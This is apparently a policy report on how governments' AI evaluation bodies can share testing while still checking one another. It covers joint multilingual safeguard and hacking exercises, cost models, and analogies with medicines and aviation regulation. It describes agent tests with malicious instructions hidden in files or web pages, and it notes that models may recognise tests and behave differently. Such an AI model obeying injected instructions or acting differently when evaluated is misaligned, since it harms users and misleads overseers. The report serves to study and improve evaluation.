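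The British and American assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro show a different benefit of having several bodies. The American assessment estimated an eight-month lag across several fields, while the British tests found a lag of only five months on short hacking tasks. A minister who saw only the American estimate might have overestimated the time available to prepare for cheap hacking tools.

Several reviewers can also miss the same problem, as they did with the configuration error in the Zero Energy network. The three organisations were collaborating on one design, so they may have shared its assumptions. A separate team attacking the network without seeing the plans might have been more likely to notice the error.

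If two teams do search separately, they can estimate how many flaws both have missed. Biologists use the same method to count fish by catching, marking and releasing some of them, then seeing how many of the next catch have marks. Suppose one team finds *a* flaws, the other finds *b*, and *m* flaws appear on both lists. The estimated total is

*ab*/*m*

If one team finds ten flaws and the other finds eight, with four in common, the estimated total is 20. Together they have found 14, so about six remain. The method assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find and that the teams search independently. In practice both teams will find the obvious flaws first, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The estimate still gives a developer a useful warning that one team's list couldn't provide, nor could two teams that merged their findings as they went along.

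### Political change, error, capture and lost access

The right kind of second body depends on which failure a government is worried about.

| Threat | What should differ between the bodies | A second body that would add little |
|---|---|---|
| Political change | The government in charge | Another agency under the same president |
| Error | Tests, methods and staff | A foreign body that repeats the same tests |
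| Capture by developers | Funding, career paths and dependence on companies | Another body that needs the same companies' goodwill |
| Loss of access | Home country or legal powers | Another foreign body when the US blocks all foreigners |

Having several bodies has so far protected best against political change. The White House could silence the US center, but it couldn't stop the UK institute from publishing. The classified benchmarking process and NIST's other testing platform provide much less of this protection because the same administration controls them.

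A second team can catch errors even if it is in the same country or outside government. ErnestScribbler used published data to check METR's trend, and Irregular tests models on real software that other evaluators don't use. A government may catch more mistakes by paying a private team to design a different test than by asking a foreign ally to rerun the government's test.

Adding bodies is less effective against capture, where a body comes to serve the industry it should be checking. Most bodies rely on the same few companies for voluntary access to models, so they share a reason to avoid offending those companies. Experts who hope to work for a developer later may also be cautious, whichever country employs them now. A body doesn't need the companies' goodwill to test open-weight models, and the EU's AI Office can demand access by law. On Ting's reasoning, one body that is independent of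 the companies could be worth more than several that aren't, but governments may not know in advance which body that will be.

An extra foreign body helps with access if a developer turns away one tester and accepts another, but not if the developer's home government excludes all foreign testers. In that case, only American testers could evaluate American models. The US center would be the obvious choice, but it can't currently publish what it finds.

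## Can countries share the work without losing that protection?

Countries can share most of the work of building tests and still keep some protection, as long as any country that relies on another's results can check them. Relying on another body's assessment in place of one's own saves money mainly by removing spare capacity, which a country needs when the other body fails. Under the earlier cost assumptions for hacking tests, a body could keep enough staff to check a partner's work for about half the cost of a full programme.

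### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who sees the model | What fails if a member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division of labour by field | Each body pays for its own field | Every body, but only for its own field | Testing in the field that member covered |
| Reliance on another body | Mostly the body that tests | Only the body that tests | Everything, if the tester leaves; almost nothing, if a relying country does |
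| Joint testing | Each body pays its own staff, and the leaders pay for most test runs | Whoever runs the tests | That member's part, or the whole exercise if it was the leader |
| A single pooled body | All members, by an agreed formula | The pooled body's staff | Part of the budget, and any staff or computers the member had lent |

If countries divided the work by field, Britain might test AI models' hacking abilities and France their chemistry abilities. This would avoid building the same tests twice, but each field would depend on one government. If France left, the others would lose its chemists and might need a year or more to replace them. Governments may also refuse to give up certain fields. A country that wants to protect its own banks and power stations has reasons to keep its hacking experts, even if a neighbour has better ones.

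Governments already rely informally on other countries' evaluations. The UK institute published its evaluation of Claude Mythos within a week, as CEPA reports, and governments without access to the model had only that report to use. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) quotes the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, as saying that many countries were extremely interested in learning from the institute. But when the institute lost early access to some American models in September, any country with no other source would have lost insight into those models too. The country that runs the tests also chooses what to test, so a country relying on it may still have to test safeguards in its own language.

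The nearest thing to a pooled body is the EU's AI Office, which acts for 27 countries. France is one of them and also keeps a national institute, so countries can pool work without closing their national bodies, though they save less that way. A single member government would find it harder to stop a pooled body from publishing, but the body's budget could depend heavily on one country. If the UK, US, Singaporean, Canadian and Australian bodies merged at their current budgets, the UK would provide about 73 percent of the total.

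### The joint testing exercises

Joint testing is the arrangement with the best record to study. The International Network published three exercises between November 2024 and July 2025.

| Exercise | Models | Languages | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama-3.1 405B | 14, in one of the three tests | School mathematics, reading comprehension, multilingual ability |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B); only Mistral Large for hacking | 10 | Safeguards in five areas; hacking |
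| July 2025 | One closed and one open-weight model as agents; two open models for hacking | 9 | Fraud and leaks of sensitive information by AI agents; hacking |

The 2024 pilot shows how one government body can expose a problem in another's result. The American, British and Singaporean institutes gave the same model the same public mathematics test. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that the model scored 89.9 percent in Singapore's test, 94.8 percent in the British one and 96.4 percent in the American one. The three teams shared their code and logs and traced the gap to limits on answer length and to the way their software extracted the final answer. Singapore's score then rose to 96.2 percent. Had Singapore tested the model alone, it would have had no obvious reason to doubt its first score.

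The reading test scores differed because the teams put in different amounts of effort. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, and it got 82.7. The British team used basic instructions and got 73.3. Neither score is a mistake, but a country's view of the model would have depended on which team it relied on. The stakes were low because the members knew the tests were probably too easy for good models and wanted to learn about the process.

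The February 2025 exercise tested whether safeguards work equally well in different languages. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, a language model graded the answers, and people from each participating institute checked the grades in the languages they knew (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, though within about 10 to 15 percent of the English results. In several languages, including Cantonese and Kiswahili, the models sometimes gave a warning followed by part of the harmful instructions.

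Human checking was important because the automated grader disagreed with people on 18.9 percent of answers in Japanese and 15 percent in Telugu. A single large body could pay native speakers to check answers, but it would have to find and manage them for every language, while the Network's members already had them on staff. This is probably the strongest practical argument for joint testing, though it applies more to safeguards than to dangerous capabilities, since an attacker can use whichever language works best.

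For the hacking part of the same exercise, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that the members sped up the review by agreeing on common prompts before the tests began, which they had not done in the pilot. The UK ran both sets of hacking tests, including one that France had built for its own use, so France contributed a test without having to run it.

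By July 2025 the members had moved on to agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 158 tasks on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Some were direct requests for something harmful. Others were innocent requests with a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page, or requests that an agent could easily handle carelessly, such as posting a text that contained a password. The larger closed model behaved safely in 46 percent of cases on average and the smaller open-weight one in 23 percent. Automated judges disagreed with people on 15 to 41 percent of the tasks, depending on the judge and language, and were usually too lenient.

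To evaluate hacking, the UK institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the same baseline tests on the same two models to check that their setups agreed. Each then changed different settings, such as the agent's instructions or how many tokens it could use. This is a sensible compromise between duplicating and dividing the work, because the shared baseline exposes differences between teams and the variations add new information.

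Reading the logs together also turned up faults in the tests. Technical problems in the test environment, such as missing files, appeared in 13 percent of one model's failed attempts and 40 percent of the other's. The instructions for one task named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was really "encrypt.py", and that error alone ruined four of ten attempts. The task came from a public benchmark, so any team that accepted the benchmark's scores without checking them would have had the same error in its results.

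### Which members could carry on alone?

A body that takes part in a joint exercise can't necessarily stand in for the others. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) used the reports on all three exercises to record what each member did. Eight of the ten members ran a model at least once, but only the UK and Singapore did so in every exercise. The institutes that led the exercises also ran the main tests and built the tools for scoring them.

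There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three exercises. In the agent exercise, Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated the test material into Kiswahili and helped analyse the hacking logs. Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own system. If Singapore had dropped out, Kenya would have had useful tasks but, as far as the reports show, no means of running them. Canada, though far richer, was in much the same position. Adan and colleagues point out that the records can't show whether either country wanted a bigger role, and that the reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's.

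A small body can get practice in running tests without leading an exercise, as Australia did when it ran its own tests in both later exercises. For the one on agents, it used researchers from the national science agency's data unit, a university and three other organisations, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. This may be a cheap way to keep skills available, but those researchers have other work and might be busy when the government needs them.

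The Network's joint exercises continued even as the US institute reduced its role. The institute co-led the pilot, did no more than comment on the hacking analysis in the second exercise, and did not take part in the third, which was the Network's largest. Losing Singapore would have disrupted the work much more, since it led part of every exercise and ran most of the tests on safeguards.

### What the Network does now

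In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, also announced that the UK would coordinate the network. Since then the network has concentrated on guidance, and Adan and colleagues found no fourth joint exercise by October 2026.

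Its members had reached consensus on many points by early 2026, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed, for instance, that evaluators should say in advance what they are trying to measure, report their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work, and include estimates of uncertainty. They had not agreed on what information to share or how closely everyone should follow a standard report template. Both questions affect how far one government can rely on another's evaluations. A government can use foreign reports much more easily if they always contain the same details, such as the number of attempts and the state of the safeguards.

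The Network's July guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), covers only part of the job. It leaves out how to build new tests and interpret the results. It also excludes attempts to break safeguards, tests of agents and trials with human subjects. These are the most expensive parts of the work, and the ones a small body most needs help with. According to AISI, the members plan to focus particularly on agents next.

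Practical cooperation has meanwhile shifted to pairs of countries. Singapore and South Korea followed the third exercise with *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a study covering 12 routine office tasks, such as setting up a new employee. The UK and US tested Kimi K3 together. In October 2026 the UK and Canada agreed to share information on frontier risks and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Staff exchanges could give Canadian testers experience in running models, which the joint exercises did not.

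Two countries can move faster than the Network's ten members, which have different aims. In February 2026 the US center, CAISI, said it would use the Network's discussions to advocate for American interests as well as for good measurement. Other governments presumably also use them to advance their own interests, without announcing it.

### Membership tiers and secrets

The Network has few formal rules. Before its first meeting, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed three kinds of membership (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*).

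| Tier | Who | Rights | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Countries with an established institute | Votes, leadership of working groups, all shared resources | Take part in everything, host meetings, keep strong cybersecurity |
| Associate | Countries whose work on AI safety is just beginning | Places in working groups and some shared resources, but no vote | Contribute to working groups and share relevant information |
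| Observer | Other countries, companies, universities, international organisations | Places in particular projects | Give expert advice |

A small secretariat would run the Network. It would have permanent places for the countries with the most developed institutes, probably the UK and the US, and perhaps one to three rotating places. Joint funding could pay for the secretariat and help poorer members take part. The proposal warns that it might be wasteful for every country to set up an institute just to join, and mentions regional institutes as an alternative.

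Tiers would give members clearer duties, which would make it safer for one country to give up its chemistry tests when another promises to run them. But Washington restricted the work of both founders in 2026, which counts against giving them permanent places. A secretariat built around them could have lost much of its usefulness when members needed it most. The tiers also give the fewest resources to the countries least able to test for themselves. That may be necessary for security, but those countries would have to take most results on trust.

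How much they would have to take on trust depends on what the larger bodies disclose. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, starts from information that would be useful to other members and asks two questions about it. Could it contain a company's trade secrets? Could a leak help someone to build more capable AI or to misuse it? The answers sort the information into three groups:

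- The UK and US should share by default their lessons from setting up an institute, standards for evaluation and risk management, definitions of AI incidents, and testing software.
- They should decide case by case on early research, forecasts, detailed test methods, and results for models that are already public.
- They should normally withhold from the Network any access to unreleased models, results from before a release, companies' technical secrets, and reports of cyberattacks on AI companies. They might still share some of this with a trusted ally.

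These limits are reasonable, but they make it harder for a country to rely on another's evaluations. The UK and US would keep pre-release results to themselves, and only those results can affect a release. The relying country also might not get the detailed methods it needs to check a report properly. Adan, Guest and Araujo note that developers may be less willing to let one body test their models if they know it will pass the results to nine others.

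Sharing too much also carries a risk. Thurnherr warns of a research "monoculture" if the institutes avoid all duplication, because a new field needs several teams to examine the same question. The pilot's mathematics scores support that. The three teams found the problem only because each had run the same test with its own code.

### Medicines, measurement and aircraft

Regulators in older fields have worked on the same problem for decades. A company that wants to sell a new medicine across the EU can apply once, through the European Medicines Agency. The agency's committee picks a team from one national regulator to lead the assessment and a team from another country to give a second view. Members from all the EU countries can question the result before the committee gives its opinion. The agency charges companies fees and passes part of the money to the regulators that do the work.

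So 27 countries get a decision from two main teams. The lead changes from one medicine to the next, which gives many regulators a reason to keep skilled assessors. The AI exercises have not rotated the lead in this way, and the UK and Singapore have led part of each one.

The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on reliance encourages regulators to use assessments from trusted counterparts abroad. But a regulator that does so remains responsible for its own decision, and it needs enough expertise to judge whether the foreign assessment fits its own circumstances. For instance, a medicine may need different storage in a hot country, and a model's safeguards may need to be tested again in another language.

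AI evaluation differs from medicines assessment in its pace, legal powers and need for secrecy. A medicine can stay on the market unchanged for decades, so a long assessment is worthwhile. The European committee has traditionally had up to 210 days, not counting pauses while the company answers questions. At the current rate measured by METR, the length of the tasks that AI models can complete would almost quadruple in that time. A drug company also can't sell a medicine without approval and has to hand over its data, while most AI evaluation bodies depend on companies' permission for access. The European agency publishes its assessment reports, but an AI body can't publish a working method of attack.

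National measurement institutes, which maintain standards such as the kilogram, have a simpler system. Under a mutual recognition arrangement that 38 countries signed in 1999, they accept one another's calibrations. To earn that trust, institutes measure the same object or quantity, then compare and publish their results. In the early 2000s, the consultancy KPMG estimated that the arrangement would save the institutes roughly €85 million, because they would no longer need to establish trust separately with each partner, and that lower barriers to trade would bring gains of more than €4 billion. If AI testing worked similarly, developers would face fewer repeated tests and might gain more than the evaluation bodies.

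The Network's pilot also, in effect, compared measurements of the same object, in this case an open-weight model. Evaluation bodies could do this regularly and publish how far apart their scores were. The analogy with physical measurement is limited, because a model, unlike a kilogram weight, may recognise a test and behave differently during it. Measurement institutes can also usually learn something by repeating a comparison years later, but new AI models need new tests, so agreement on last year's tests is weaker evidence of agreement on next year's.

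The Boeing 737 MAX shows how relying on another country's assessment can go wrong. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft in 2017, leaving much of the checking to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. Many regulators elsewhere then approved it by relying largely on the FAA's assessment rather than repeating the work. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

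Other regulators then stopped relying on the FAA. China grounded the aircraft on March 11, 2019 and the EU on March 12, a day before the United States. The European regulator carried out its own review, including test flights, and let the MAX fly again in January 2021, 70 days after the FAA had. It could do this because it also certifies Airbus aircraft, so it employs engineers with the right skills. A country without such engineers could still have grounded the aircraft, but would have had to rely on someone else's judgment about when to let it fly again.

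An AI evaluation body has less power than an aviation regulator. Any country can close its airspace to an aircraft, and owners can't easily hide one. Few evaluation bodies can order a company to withdraw a model, and no one can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The review of the Boeing 737 MAX also took almost two years, while the aircraft was grounded. A government that discovers a dangerous ability in a public model will have far less time.

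### How much must a relying body keep?

Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) states that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of frontier AI alone. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) similarly argues that countries other than the US and China can't match those two and shouldn't try to do everything themselves, but need some capacity of their own. For an evaluation body, the useful minimum is enough capacity to notice errors in a partner's work and to take over for a while if the partner stops.

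Suppose a body relies on a partner's hacking tests for 12 models a year and repeats the tests on four of those models. Under the earlier cost assumptions, it might spend the following.

| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Secure test environment, with 3 engineers | $1.00m |
| Leadership, reports and contact with developers, with 2 staff | $0.50m |
| 2 engineers who can build tests | $0.50m |
| Repeating the tests on 4 of the 12 models | $0.52m |
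| A tenth of the cost of the shared tests | $0.28m |
| **Total** | **$2.80m** |

A full programme cost $5.86 million, so the body would save a little over half. Cutting the two engineers and the repeated tests would save another million dollars, but the body could then not check its partner or replace that partner.

Some checks take very little work. If technical faults affect 13 percent of a partner's failed runs, as they did for the less affected model in the July 2025 exercise, reading 17 of those runs at random gives a 91 percent chance of finding at least one faulty run. If faults affect 40 percent, reading five gives a 92 percent chance. These checks require the partner to share its logs, and logs of hacking attempts are sensitive, so a country should settle access to logs before it gives up its own tests.

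Repeating tests on a third of the models will quickly reveal a problem that affects every result, but is much less likely to catch an isolated mistake. If the partner gets one model out of 12 wrong, a body that retests four at random has only a one in three chance of picking that model. It would do better to choose the models that matter most to its own ministers, or those with surprising results, and perhaps one at random so that the partner can't predict the whole list.

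Rerunning the partner's tests with the partner's software can also reproduce any errors in that software. The two engineers should build a few tasks of their own and keep them private. If a model fails all the shared tasks but passes several of the private ones, somebody needs to find out why. Building their own tasks would also give the engineers regular practice at the work they would have to take over.

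A body without access to closed models can still check a partner's competence. The two can cheaply run the same tests on an open-weight model, as the three institutes did in the pilot, and compare scores. Close agreement would make the partner's reports on closed models more believable, though it can't show that the partner tried as hard when testing those models or reported everything it found.

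A relying body would need more time to take over the work than to check it. A network like Zero Energy takes five months to build. In that time, the tasks that leading models can complete become about 2.1 times as long at the UK institute's estimated rate for hacking, or 2.6 times at METR's faster rate for software. A relying body should therefore hold copies of tests at least that much harder than today's best models can manage, so that the tests stay useful until new ones are ready. A team that had never built a network would probably need more than five months, and so would need even harder tests.

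The body also needs access agreements with developers while its partner is still working. Few companies would set up access for an unfamiliar tester in the two weeks before a launch, so the body should use them for some of the four models it tests each year.
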